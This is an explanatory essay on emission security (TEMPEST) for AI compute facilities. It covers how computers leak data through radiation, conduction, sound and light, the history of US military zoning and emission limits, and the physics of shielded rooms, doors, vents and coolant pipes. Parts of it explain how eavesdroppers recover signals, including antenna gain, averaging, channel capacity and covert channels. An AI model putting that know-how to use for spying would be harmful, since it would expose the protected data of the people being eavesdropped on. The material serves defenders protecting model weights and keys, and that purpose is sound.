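# Shielding, air gaps and physical zoning: protecting AI compute facilities from electronic eavesdropping

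## What computers leak, and what a spy could want from an AI facility

Emission security means protecting electronic equipment from eavesdroppers who pick up the signals it gives off, without touching its network. Every computer emits radio waves, sound and light and puts small disturbances on its power cable, and some of these emissions depend on the data inside. An unintended signal that reveals what a machine is processing is called a compromising emanation. TEMPEST began as a cover name at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and is now the US and NATO name for the study of such signals and for the standards that limit them. NSA's *TEMPEST*, a partly declassified internal history, gives rough distances of half a mile or more for signals through the air and a mile or more for signals on wires and water pipes.

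Armies and embassies have dealt with this problem since the 1940s. AI companies began to face it recently, because the models they train are now valuable enough to justify a serious intelligence operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, calls for radio shielding and conditioned power in buildings that hold the most capable models. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the top of a scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024. It means protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

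### How a current comes to carry data through the air

A steady current in a wire produces a steady magnetic field, which fades quickly with distance and carries no energy away. When the current changes, the magnetic field changes too and produces a changing electric field, which in turn produces a magnetic field, and the two travel outward together as a radio wave. Any conductor whose current switches on and off therefore acts as an antenna, even if it wasn't designed as one, and a digital computer is full of such conductors.

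Markus Kuhn's *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006) explains that each switching event emits a short impulse that spreads across a wide range of radio frequencies. Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into sine waves of different frequencies, shows that most of an impulse's energy lies at frequencies between zero and the inverse of its duration. An impulse that lasts one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) therefore covers the radio spectrum from 0 to about 1 gigahertz (GHz). Broadcasters and telephone networks use parts of this range, but an eavesdropper can tune to any quiet part and still find the impulse there.

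The impulse reveals data because its presence or strength depends on the data being sent. In an old cathode-ray monitor, the electron beam switches on or off at the edge of each letter, so the listener receives a bright line at each edge, and these outlines are enough to make the text readable. On a digital video cable, each colour is a pattern of ones and zeros, and different patterns radiate with different strengths at a given frequency. Kuhn recovered text from a laptop 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls, in an office building with well over a hundred other computers.

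Computers also leak through a less direct mechanism, which matters more for servers. A computer's clock is a regular pulse of current that keeps its circuits in step, and it radiates a strong, steady tone. *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals* (Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu, 2017) explains that busy memory draws more current at each tick than idle memory, so the tone strengthens and weakens with memory activity. This is amplitude modulation, which AM radio stations use to carry speech. If the activity alternates at a frequency f, two weaker tones called sidebands appear at the clock frequency plus f and minus f.

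Zajic and her co-authors also describe a control. When they made a processor alternate between additions and memory loads about 79,000 times a second, a peak appeared at 79 kilohertz, but it vanished when the processor alternated between additions and more additions. The radio signal therefore depends on what the processor is doing. Inferring data from the kind of instruction requires a further link between the two. For example, a program may run different instructions after a secret 1 than after a secret 0.

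### Four ways out

Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, lists seven recognised TEMPEST phenomena, some of them closely related. For a building, they can be grouped into four leakage paths.

Radiation through the air is the best-known kind of leak, since the listener needs no contact with the target. Cables often leak more than chips because a long wire makes a better antenna.

Conduction is less obvious and can reach further. A changing current induces a faint copy of itself in any nearby conductor, and a telephone line or water pipe then carries the copy out of the building instead of letting it spread in all directions. Kuhn recounts a case from the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, in which the cipher machine in the French embassy in London leaked its unencrypted telex text as weak high-frequency pulses on the cables leaving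 the building. Equipment can also disturb its own power supply. NSA engineers found that the voltage on the power lines of rotor cipher machines fluctuated with the number of rotors in motion, and named the effect power line modulation.

Sound doesn't carry as far. According to the NSA, a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording. Shotgun microphones and parabolic dishes worked at hundreds of feet, but only with a clear path to the equipment, so the main danger was a microphone inside the room, such as a bugged telephone. Ordinary acoustic tiles helped the spy, because they removed echoes and made the signal clearer.

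A screen's light can reveal what it displays to anyone who can see the screen, and sometimes to someone who can't. A cathode-ray tube draws its picture one point at a time, so the flicker of its glow on a wall or the user's face contains the whole image in sequence. Kuhn reconstructed readable text from such reflections with a fast light sensor. The method fails on flat panels, which address a whole row of points at once. Indicator lamps can also leak data if the data line drives them directly.

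### Side channels and covert channels

All of these are side channels, physical leaks that equipment produces in normal operation and that a listener only has to receive. In a covert channel, malicious software or a hidden component inside uses the same physics to send data out on purpose. For example, a program could switch the memory between busy and idle in a pattern that a receiver outside can decode.

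The difference matters for defence because the covert sender can choose what to transmit, compress it, repeat it and protect it against errors, whereas the side-channel listener has to work with whatever the machine emits. But the covert sender must first get into the system. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is mostly about covert channels in the sense used here. Its adversary is a data-centre owner who has agreed to monitoring under an international agreement and cheats. Figures for that adversary do not carry over to a spy outside the fence of an honest owner, or vice versa.

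### Measuring a leak

Engineers express signal gains and losses in decibels (dB). A decibel figure is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two powers. Because power is proportional to the square of field strength, the same figure is twenty times the logarithm of the ratio between two field strengths. The scale is convenient because successive losses add up, so a wall that removes 7 dB and a shield that removes 60 dB together remove 67 dB.

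| Loss in decibels | Power falls by a factor of | Field strength falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 60 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 100,000 |

In free space, a radio wave spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius, so doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB. Ten times the distance means a loss of 20 dB. Building materials add little to this. Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), cites measurements of 3.8 dB for a double plasterboard wall and 7 dB for a wall of 200-millimetre concrete blocks, so an ordinary block wall weakens the signal about as much as doubling the distance. The loss through whole buildings ranges from roughly 5 to 45 dB, and he advises anyone who sets a standard to count on only 5 dB.

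The 6 dB rule holds in the far field, where the wave travels independently of its source. The far field begins at a distance of roughly the wavelength divided by 2π. Closer in, in the near field, the fields are still tied to the circuit and fade much faster. At 1 GHz the wavelength is 30 centimetres and the far field begins about 5 centimetres from the source. At 215 kilohertz the wavelength is 1.4 kilometres and the near field extends past 200 metres. Zajic and colleagues measured both cases at distances of up to 3 metres. Their model for 215 kilohertz combines a field that falls with the square of the distance and one that falls with the cube, so each doubling of distance weakens the signal by between 12 and 18 dB. At about 1 and 2.6 GHz the 6 dB rule fitted well, and the sidebands were still detectable at 3 metres. However, they tested a small circuit board with no other logic active on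 its chip, which is about the easiest kind of target.

Distance and walls are only half of the account, since the eavesdropper can win some of the loss back. Kuhn puts both halves into one formula for the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the wanted signal relative to the background:

S/N = (E × G_antenna × G_processing) / (a_distance × a_wall × N_background × f_receiver)

Here E is the field strength that a test standard allows the device to emit, the two G terms are the listener's gains from the antenna and from signal processing, and the two a terms are the losses from distance and walls. N_background is the radio noise at the listener's position, and f_receiver is the noise that the receiver adds. Six television-type antennas, small enough to hide behind a window, give about 16 dB of gain. Averaging helps with any signal that repeats, because the signal adds up faster than the random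 noise. Averaging a hundred repetitions gains 20 dB, which offsets a tenfold increase in distance. A screen repeats its picture at least 60 times a second, which is why screens were the classic target.

How much information can a leak of a given quality carry? The Shannon-Hartley theorem sets the ceiling:

C = B log2(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz (the width of the slice of spectrum in use), and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain ratio of powers. If signal and noise are equally strong in a slice 1 megahertz wide, the SNR is 1, log2(2) is 1, and the capacity is 1 million bits per second. Moving the listener ten times further away weakens the signal by 20 dB, which reduces the SNR to 0.01 and the capacity to about 14,400 bits per second. A shield that weakens the signal by another 40 dB reduces the capacity to 1.4 bits per second.

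The capacity never quite reaches zero, so a defender has to decide how large a leak to accept. The formula also assumes ideal coding. A covert sender can come fairly close to that, but a side channel will normally deliver much less useful information than its capacity, because nobody designed it for communication.

### Inside an AI hall

Most of the classic research dealt with cipher machines and office screens, whereas the basic unit of an AI hall is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models and usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). In the Vera Rubin system, as the chip designer NVIDIA described it in 2026, a single rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors and weighs about 4,000 pounds. Some 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack, with a total length of more than two miles, connect the GPUs so that they work as one. A pod consists of 40 racks of various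 kinds and contains 1,152 GPUs. Optical fibre carries most of the traffic between racks, so the copper, which radiates, is mainly inside them.

Power comes in on heavy conductors. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, Jake Roach's 2026 report for Tom's Hardware, puts the draw of one rack running in the lab at over 200 kilowatts. In the current generation, alternating current at 415 or 480 volts reaches the rack, where power shelves convert it to direct current at about 50 volts; a newer design does the conversion in a separate cabinet and supplies 800 volts. The draw swings with the workload, which is a large-scale form of power line modulation. NVIDIA now fits capacitors that smooth the swings to protect the electricity grid. They store 400 joules per GPU, or about 29 kilojoules per rack, enough to run a 200-kilowatt rack for a seventh of a second. The capacitors may also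 blur fast changes, but they are too small to hide the start or end of a long job on their own.

All this power ends up as heat. Racks of the previous generation used both fans and liquid, while the Vera Rubin trays have no fans and are cooled entirely by water or a glycol mixture in closed pipes. Air cooling needs large openings in the walls, and liquid cooling needs pipes through them. Each opening and pipe, like each power feed and cable, is a penetration in a room sealed against radio waves. The hall is also loud, at 80 to 90 decibels of sound by Roach's guess, which makes it hard to eavesdrop with a hidden microphone, though NVIDIA expects fanless racks to make data centres quieter in time.

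### What a listener could want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. Thiergart and colleagues also list the models' inputs and outputs, and research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. They treat the theft of cryptographic keys alongside the theft of weights.

The things a spy could want differ enormously in size. MIRI's example model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, and NVIDIA is already designing for models with a trillion parameters. A typical encryption key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, about two billion times smaller than MIRI's example. A page of a prompt or answer is a few thousand bytes. A research secret can be a large body of code or a single sentence about which training method worked. At 5 kilobits per second, the 70-gigabyte model would take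 over three years to send, and the key would take a twentieth of a second.

Thiergart and colleagues rely on this gap for one of their defences, a hardware limit on how much data can leave the systems holding the weights. They state that this defence assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Such a limit does very little to protect a key, which is small enough to pass through any useful connection, even one slow enough to protect the weights. A stolen key is useful only to a thief who also has the encrypted data, but a state that records traffic or steals a disk may well have it. NSA likewise ranked the loss of the daily keys as the worst thing that could happen with its cipher machines.

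How often a chip uses the data matters as well as its size. An accelerator applies the same weights repeatedly to different inputs, so a listener can observe each weight many times but may have only one chance to observe a prompt. *Kraken* (2026), one of several experiments on AI chips, exploits this repetition.

Owners of such facilities have five physical defences. Distance keeps listeners outside a control zone, an area the owner controls tightly enough to exclude eavesdroppers, so that the signal fades into background noise before it reaches them. Shielding surrounds a rack, room or building with metal and filters the lines that pass through it. Cable separation keeps red wires, which carry sensitive data in readable form, away from black wires, which carry encrypted or harmless data and may lead outside. Optical fibre replaces copper with glass, which does not conduct current or radiate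 at radio frequencies. An air gap removes every network connection to the outside, so an intruder who has got into the machines can get data out only through the physical channels or a person carrying a disk.

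## 1943 to the 1960s: discovery of the leak, and distance as the first defence

The US Army adopted distance as its first defence during the Second World War, although the engineers who found the leak had recommended other remedies. Most of what the public knows about that decision comes from a single account, *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973). David Boak, an NSA official who lectured new employees on the history of American cipher equipment, drew on the manufacturer's wartime records. A 1972 article on TEMPEST in NSA's in-house journal, *Cryptologic Spectrum*, shares much of his wording, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

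### A perfect cipher that leaked

The Army and Navy relied on one-time tape for their secret teleprinter messages. A teleprinter represents each character as five electrical units, each on or off. A mixer compared each unit with the matching unit on a paper tape of random characters, the key, and sent "on" wherever the two differed. For example, the letter A (11000) combined with the key character 10011 went out as 01011. If the key is truly random and nobody uses it twice, an interceptor without the tape cannot recover the message with any amount of computing power.

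Bell Telephone supplied the mixer, the 131-B2. In 1943 a Bell researcher noticed that each time a mixer in the laboratory stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the building. He examined the spikes and found that he could read the message from them. Five relays represented the five units of a character, and according to Crypto Museum they did not all operate at the same instant, so the spikes revealed the character. The strength of the cipher made no difference, because the relays handled the text before encryption. Crypto Museum therefore lists protection against compromising emanations among the conditions for one-time tape to be fully secure.

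Bell had assured the military that the machine was secure, and now had to tell the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, that it wasn't. Signal Corps officers doubted that anyone could use such tiny signals outside a laboratory, and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up their equipment in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from an Army cipher centre and about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later had recovered about 75% of the plain text.

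Boak remarks that few people have matched that speed. Bell's engineers had an advantage over a foreign spy, since they were attacking their own company's machine. But the test still answered the officers' objection, because the receiver was in a building across a public street.

### Why the Army rejected the repair

Over the next six months or so, Bell identified three kinds of leak: radiation through the air, conduction along wires, and magnetic fields around the relays. The magnetic fields were very hard to suppress, but even strong ones disappeared within about 30 feet. Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its wires, and masking the signals with electrical noise.

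Shielding, filtering and masking were all difficult because the leak covered so much of the spectrum, from nearly zero hertz to the gigahertz range. Five copies of one model could each radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and a single machine's emissions could change from day to day with humidity or wear on its contacts. A shield had to work against all these signals. A filter had to be nearly perfect, which made it large, heavy and expensive. On the outgoing line, it also had to let the encrypted message through. Noise strong enough to mask the leak could disturb television pictures and aircraft beacons.

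Bell nevertheless built a shielded and filtered mixer, the 131-A1, in the first attempt to add protection to finished equipment. The physics was sound, but the Signal Corps rejected the mixer for practical reasons. The enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and limited the operators' access to the controls. The Army had also hoped for a kit that it could send to units in the field, but this design required shipping every machine back for rebuilding during the war.

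Instead, the Signal Corps warned commanders about the leak and advised them to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. This needed no new equipment and could start at once. Boak describes it as the only other solution the Signal Corps could think of, and gives no technical reason for the figure. The figure conflicts with the test, because the zone's radius was only 50 feet and Bell's engineers had picked up the signal from 80 feet. By the free-space rule, the signal at the edge of the zone would have been about 4 dB stronger than the one they received.

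### Rediscovery and the 200-foot rule

After the war most of the people involved returned to civilian life, the files were scattered or destroyed, and the military forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 while experimenting with the same mixer. Its technicians read plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line, the wire that carried the encrypted message out of the building. The wartime zone did not protect against this, because the wire carried the leak beyond it.

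The CIA notified the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), NSA's predecessor. Engineers soon fitted filters to the signal and power lines, and these worked fairly well against leakage along those lines. The filters had no effect on radiation through the air, so AFSA sent its signals intelligence sites a letter with three options. A site could control the area within 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their signals masked each other, or obtain a waiver for operational necessity.

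The date of the letter is uncertain. Boak gives November 1953 with a question mark. Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1995) puts the instructions before the new NSA began testing its equipment. An earlier date seems more likely, because NSA replaced AFSA in 1952.

Boak calls the figure of 200 feet quite arbitrary. Nobody had shown that interception became impractical at that distance. AFSA chose the largest zone that it thought most stations could manage, and it knew that reading a machine from so far away was much harder with the receivers of the time. In free space, moving from the 80 feet of the Varick Street test to 200 feet weakens the signal by about 8 dB. Kuhn's six television-type antennas provide twice that in gain, so a spy with a better antenna than Bell's might have made up the whole loss.

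NSA then tested the rest of its equipment and found, in Johnson's words, that "everything radiated". He reports that signals from mixers, typewriters and other machines were readable hundreds of feet away. Boak, who worked in the field, says more cautiously that ordinary teleprinters and mixers were usually quite difficult to exploit much beyond 200 feet. If he is right, the rule gave reasonable protection for typical machines, but with little margin.

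### From land to machines: the first emission limits

While commanders controlled their zones, engineers tried to weaken the signal at its source. By 1955 they had modified teleprinters so that all the relays operated at once and produced one spike per character instead of five. The size of the spike still varied with the character, so analysts could read it quickly. Engineers also tried a balanced ten-wire system meant to make every signal look the same, but could not keep it balanced. They tried replacing electricity with hydraulics, but this proved too cumbersome.

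The Naval Research Laboratory found a better method in late 1956. It ran the critical circuits at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120, and at microamperes instead of milliamperes. NSA combined this low-level keying with a little shielding and filtering. Signals that an eavesdropper could in theory have used half a mile away were now undetectable beyond 20 feet. In free space, that reduction in range corresponds to about 42 dB.

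Most users did not adopt low-level signalling. Communications staff feared that such weak signals would be unreliable over long cables, through switchboards or with several machines attached, so NSA let them choose between the low level and the old high one. Almost all installations went into service without full suppression. Even CRITICOM, the urgent intelligence-reporting network over which NSA had the most control, lacked it.

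In 1958 the Military Communications-Electronics Board, a body under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, adopted the first US policy that limited emissions across the armed services. Its objective was to keep classified information off equipment that radiated beyond the normal area of physical control, which the board set at 50 feet. NAG-1, an NSA document, specified the test measurements, the sensitivity of the instruments and a set of curves. If a machine's emissions rose above a curve, testers had to assume that a listener could detect them beyond 50 feet, and the machine needed more suppression.

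The new limit was smaller than the 200-foot zone because it was a target for designers, who had to make machines quiet enough for a small area of land. The earlier rule had accepted the machine as it was and required the commander to find enough land around it. Boak concedes that 50 feet was also somewhat arbitrary, but designers needed some figure to work to. Later standards use the same trade-off between distance and emissions, with several equipment classes for several sizes of zone.

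The policy had no budget, no deadline and no order of priority. Canada and the United Kingdom adopted it in 1959. In the same year, a national plan extended the concern beyond cipher machines to all equipment that processed classified information, including computers.

### The Flexowriter

Such rules proved difficult to apply almost immediately. US intelligence agencies wanted to standardise the devices that fed data into their computers, and a leading candidate was the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter that could also punch tape and cards. The US Communications Security Board's committee on compromising emanations, set up in 1960, arranged tests. Investigators could typically read a Flexowriter's emanations from more than 1,000 feet away, and in one case from 3,200 feet, even in a very noisy electrical environment.

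A related test also cast doubt on the idea that running many machines at once would mask their signals. NSA drove a van full of receivers away from its own building, where dozens of machines were running. Close to the wall, the van picked up a jumble of signals. Most had faded by the time it reached a petrol station about 600 feet away, but the investigators could still read one machine, a Justowriter. Ten teleprinters might mask one another, but many machines with weak signals do not mask one with a strong signal, especially at a distance where the weak signals have faded.

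The committee banned existing Flexowriters from classified work overseas. Within the United States it allowed them for Confidential information, the lowest level of classification, if the owner controlled a zone of 400 feet. A shielded enclosure or a waiver could exempt a user from these limits. Testers could typically read the machine at 1,000 feet, so the zone only reduced the risk. Most users could not afford the technical repairs. The CIA stopped using the machines, while most signals intelligence sites kept using them under waivers.

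The committee then spent two years negotiating a national policy with some 22 agencies. The policy was to bind civilian departments as well as the military, make the NAG-1 tests a condition for buying new equipment and set a deadline for removing unsuppressed machines. In December 1964 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, signed the directive that implemented it. NSA's implementing rules took effect in June 1966, 23 years after the spikes appeared on Bell's oscilloscope.

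### What distance buys

How much distance costs depends on how much land the owner already has. The area of a circular zone grows with the square of its radius, and received power in free space falls with the square of distance, so twice the land gives 3 dB of protection and ten times the land gives 10 dB. A radius of 50 feet encloses less than a fifth of an acre, 200 feet nearly 3 acres, and 400 feet about 11.5 acres. A zone out to 3,200 feet, the longest range in the Flexowriter tests, would need about 740 acres. Matching the 42 dB gained from low-level keying by distance alone would take more than 15,000 times the original area.

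An army base or a large rural site may already have the first part of this protection. NSA had no shielded enclosure at its first operations building at Fort Meade, in Maryland. It inspected the surrounding area periodically and sent out mobile equipment to measure what was escaping. Boak also thought it might be wasteful to suppress radiation from equipment in missile silos and underground command centres, where a listener could hardly get close enough to receive it. In a city, however, someone else usually owns the building across the street, so a listener could get closer.

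A zone has no effect on conducted signals, so AFSA's sites also needed filters. Telephone lines were a particular danger. In one test, NSA placed the keyboard of a KL-15 cipher machine a few feet from a telephone handset at Fort Meade and recorded the sound from another handset about 25 miles away. Each key had a distinct sound, which survived even though the telephone system encrypted and decrypted the call on the way.

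NSA also worried that traces of the plain text could alter the encrypted signal, perhaps by slightly changing the timing or shape of its pulses. If that happened on a radio link, anyone who received the transmission could study it in a well-equipped laboratory without approaching the site. NSA collected samples of US traffic for several years to look for this effect, but Boak knew of no proven case in operational traffic.

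A 1962 case in Japan showed that inspecting the land in a zone is weaker protection than controlling it. An officer was inspecting the 200-foot zone around a small US cipher centre when he found a concealed antenna under the eaves of a hospital carport, with wires leading through the wall. The hospital was perhaps 100 feet from the centre, well inside the zone, but the Japanese government controlled it. An aerial on the hospital roof pointed straight at the cipher centre, while those around it pointed towards Tokyo. The hidden antenna had vanished by the next day and no one recovered it, so the evidence is circumstantial.

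Eavesdropping equipment may be hidden inside an embassy's own walls. In 1964 US officials found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, along with a metal grid buried in the concrete ceiling above the communications area and a wire leading away from it. Boak does not establish what the grid was for. The microphones also threatened cipher machines, because NSA found that ordinary ones, probably planted to record conversations, could pick up machine sounds clearly enough to exploit. Searchers found such microphones in Prague, Budapest and Warsaw too.

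Even where the land is secure, a fixed distance protects less as receivers improve. AFSA had justified its 200 feet partly by the instruments available in the early 1950s. Kuhn notes that cheaper computing has since given amateurs the signal processing needed to read a modern screen, which only well-funded spies once had. The distance also has to be reconsidered whenever the equipment changes, as the Flexowriter showed.

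Distance remained useful. Boak estimated that very few US installations were under attack, and that any success was probably fragmentary, expensive and, in most places, risky for the listener. Spies had easier options, such as stealing keys, recruiting staff or collecting unencrypted messages. He expected them to turn to emanations as the US closed off those options. For places such as Moscow, where a large interception effort could operate at close range, he considered a fully shielded room the only complete protection NSA had found.

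## 1950s to 1990s: shielded rooms, filters and shielded racks

A shielded room weakens radiated signals far more than distance can on any site an owner is likely to control. The usual US requirement is 100 dB, and a listener would have to move 100,000 times further away for distance alone to weaken the signal as much. Shielding the whole room also avoids one of the Signal Corps' objections to Bell's shielded mixer, because the operators work inside the shield and can reach the controls. But people inside need doors, air, power and cables, each of which requires a hole in the shield.

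NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a handbook from the US Navy's construction command, describes how builders learned to treat these holes. By then many Navy systems needed more than 20,000 square feet (1,858 square metres) of shielded floor space.

### What the metal does

A shielded room is a Faraday cage, a closed box of conducting metal. A radio wave that reaches the metal drives currents in it, and these currents produce a second wave that cancels most of the first on the far side.

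Engineers divide the loss into two main parts, reflection and absorption. Reflection occurs because the wave and the metal are badly matched. In the far field, the ratio of a wave's electric field to its magnetic field (its impedance) is 377 ohms, whereas the impedance of a metal surface is a tiny fraction of an ohm, so most of the energy bounces back. The rest enters the metal, where it drives currents and turns into heat. The total shielding effectiveness in decibels is

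SE = R + A + C

where R is the reflection loss, A is the absorption loss, and C is a small correction for waves that bounce around inside the metal. NAVFAC ignores C once absorption exceeds about 10 dB.

Absorption depends on the skin depth, the distance in which the field inside the metal falls to 37% of its strength at the surface. Each skin depth costs the signal 8.7 dB. For a sheet of thickness t,

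δ = √(ρ / (π × f × μ)) and A = 8.7 × t / δ

Here δ is the skin depth, ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency, and μ is the permeability, which measures how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. The skin depth shrinks as the frequency rises, so thin metal easily blocks high-frequency signals.

MIRI works through an example of mild steel at 800 MHz, the frequency of a common memory clock. The skin depth is about 7 micrometres, so a sheet 1 millimetre thick is about 140 skin depths thick and absorbs more than 1,200 dB, far more than any instrument could measure. A layer of 0.08 millimetres would be enough to absorb 100 dB. These estimates are cautious, because 7 micrometres is the skin depth of steel with no magnetic response.

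Any 800 MHz signal that a listener detects outside a steel room has therefore come through an opening. Thicker steel would make no difference.

### The exception: slow magnetic fields

Metal is a much weaker barrier to slowly changing magnetic fields, such as those around a transformer or a heavy power cable. At 1 kilohertz the near field extends about 48 kilometres, so any practical shield lies well within it. Close to a loop of current, the magnetic field is strong and the electric field is weak. This makes the wave's impedance low, much closer to that of the metal, so the metal reflects little of the energy.

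Absorption has to provide most of the shielding, but the skin depth at low frequencies is large. At 1 kilohertz it is about 2 millimetres in copper, so a 1-millimetre copper sheet absorbs only about 4 dB. Steel absorbs more because its permeability at low frequencies is more than 200 times that of copper. Its skin depth is about 0.4 millimetres, so a 1-millimetre sheet absorbs about 20 dB. Designers therefore choose the metal and its thickness mainly to meet the low-frequency magnetic requirement. MIRI cites a 2019 measurement by Guo and Sun in which even a centimetre of copper had almost no further effect on the field below 200 hertz, while at 100 kilohertz nothing got through.

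Slowly varying fields can carry data only at low rates. A channel 1 kilohertz wide with equal signal and noise power has a capacity of 1,000 bits per second, which is still enough to carry a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

### Seams

NAVFAC ranks the features that limit a real enclosure's shielding, from most to least important: doors, bolted or gasketed seams, metal conductors that pass through the wall, and finally vents and drains.

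A seam leaks where a gap blocks the currents that must flow across it to cancel the wave. A voltage builds up across the gap, which then radiates on the other side like an antenna. The length of the gap matters more than its width, and a gap half a wavelength long radiates very efficiently. Half a wavelength is 15 centimetres at 1 GHz and 1.5 centimetres at 10 GHz, which is similar to the spacing between bolts. A bolted seam can therefore perform well at 1 MHz and badly at 10 GHz.

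Builders make shielded rooms in two main ways. One is to bolt together plywood panels faced on both sides with thin galvanised steel, clamping each joint between thicker steel plates. This is quick, and the owner can take the room apart and move it. The other way is to weld steel sheets, usually 2 to 6 millimetres thick, to a metal frame. Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from a door manufacturer, gives initial attenuation of more than 100 dB for bolted rooms, more than 120 dB for welded ones and more than 50 dB for foil-lined ones.

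The heat of welding buckles floor sheets and can twist a door frame until the door no longer seals. A large welded box also expands and contracts with temperature, and its welds may crack where it joins the building's fixed columns, so designers may have to include expansion joints.

### Doors

Most shielded doors seal with fingerstock, rows of thin beryllium-copper springs that press against the opposite surface and scrape off oxide as the door closes. In a knife-edge door, a metal blade around the edge slides between recessed rows of these springs. Other doors use a gasket of woven metal mesh. A pneumatic door uses air pressure instead of springs or a gasket, expanding until its metal faces press against the frame. NAVFAC considers this the best seal, but the door typically takes seven seconds or more to open, which is a drawback in a fire.

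In *Study of EMI/RFI Seals on Shielded-Enclosure Personnel Access Doors*, Axford (1982) tested three such doors at the US Army's construction research laboratory, one with a double mesh gasket, one with fingerstock and one with a knife edge. All three were supposed to provide 80 dB of shielding from 150 kHz to 10 GHz. As delivered, only the knife-edge door reached 80 dB at every test point, and it did so only at 200 kHz. At 2.5 GHz, all three doors fell below 80 dB at one or more test points.

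Axford cleaned the doors and left them for four months, while people opened each one only once or twice a week. The shielding fell by 10 dB or more at most test points. The mesh had flattened, and the springs had collected a residue that kept the metal surfaces apart. Cleaning and lubricating the two doors with springs restored their shielding to well above 80 dB at 200 kilohertz. Cleaning worked poorly on the mesh, and Axford expected owners to replace it at least once a year. Moisture harmed all three seals. Because he tested only one door of each type, the results are weak evidence for ranking the designs, but they are stronger evidence that the shielding of such doors can decline quickly.

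Krieger says its doors weaken electric fields and radio waves by more than 60 dB from 1 kHz to 18 GHz, based on the worst results from independent laboratories. This is useful protection, but it does not guarantee the 100 dB that the NSA requires.

Shielded doors are also hard to combine with soundproofing and high-security locks. According to *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, an article in the engineering trade magazine *In Compliance*, no door on the market combined 100 dB of shielding with the soundproofing that secure rooms normally need. Installers usually have to take a high-security lock apart to fit it into a shielded door, which voids the lock's security rating. The usual solution is two doors, one to block radio waves and one to block sound and intruders, with a small vestibule or a deep frame between them.

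### Air vents

A hole for air does not have to let radio waves through. A metal tube works as a waveguide, a pipe for radio waves, but only above a certain cutoff frequency. Below it, half a wavelength is too long to fit across the tube, and the field dies away along its length. For a rectangular tube whose wider side is a, with c the speed of light, the cutoff frequency is

f_c = c / (2 × a)

and the loss over a length L, at a frequency f below cutoff, is

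SE = 27.3 × (L / a) × √(1 − (f / f_c)²) dB

Far below cutoff, the square root is close to 1, so a cell attenuates the signal by about 27 dB for each cell width of depth. A loss of 100 dB therefore requires a depth of about 3.7 cell widths. Manufacturers fill a duct with a metal honeycomb of many narrow cells, which together give the air a large opening.

NAVFAC describes a typical vent for rooms built to NSA's requirements as a honeycomb one inch deep with cells a quarter of an inch (6.3 millimetres) wide. Treating each cell as a square tube gives a cutoff of 23.6 GHz. At 1 GHz the vent provides about 109 dB. At 10 GHz the square root drops to 0.91, which gives 99 dB, so the typical vent just about meets the requirement, with no margin. Another military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-419A*, recommends staying below a third of the cutoff frequency, which limits quarter-inch cells to 8 GHz and eighth-inch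 cells to 16 GHz. Narrower or deeper cells restrict airflow more, so the designer must allow for the pressure drop when choosing fans.

The joint around the vent can compromise the room's shielding. ETS-Lindgren's *EMI and RFI Shielded Waveguide Air Vents* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, recommends soldering, brazing or welding the vent in place, and offers conductive gaskets where these are not feasible. NAVFAC told designers to forbid gaskets there, because vibration, moisture and changing temperatures corrode the contact between the metals. NAVFAC's rule seems wiser for a vent that nobody will inspect for years.

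### Pipes and the problem of water

The same principle applies to pipes. An air-filled metal tube half an inch in diameter has a cutoff of about 13.9 GHz. At 10 GHz it provides about 22 dB of attenuation for each diameter of length, so a tube about 58 millimetres long provides 100 dB. A one-inch tube has a cutoff of 6.9 GHz and lets a 10 GHz signal through. NAVFAC therefore calls for a honeycomb insert in most pipes wider than half an inch, and the designer again has to allow for the pressure loss.

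Filling a half-inch tube with water lowers its cutoff from 13.9 GHz to about 1.5 GHz. Radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water than in air, because water's relative permittivity, a measure of its response to electric fields, is about 80, and wave speed is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. The wavelength shrinks by the same factor, so some waves too long to fit into the empty tube can fit into the filled one.

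When a plastic coolant pipe passes through a metal collar in the wall, the collar acts as the waveguide. The plastic is nearly transparent to radio waves, so the water sets the cutoff frequency. *MIL-HDBK-419A* restricts its simple attenuation formulas to air-filled tubes at least three times as long as they are wide. NAVFAC's half-inch rule also matches the formula for air, so it may not apply to a pipe full of coolant. Water absorbs microwaves strongly near 10 GHz but much less at 1 or 2 GHz, so the shielding is probably weakest just above the cutoff of the water-filled collar. The safest course is to test the pipe while it is full of coolant.

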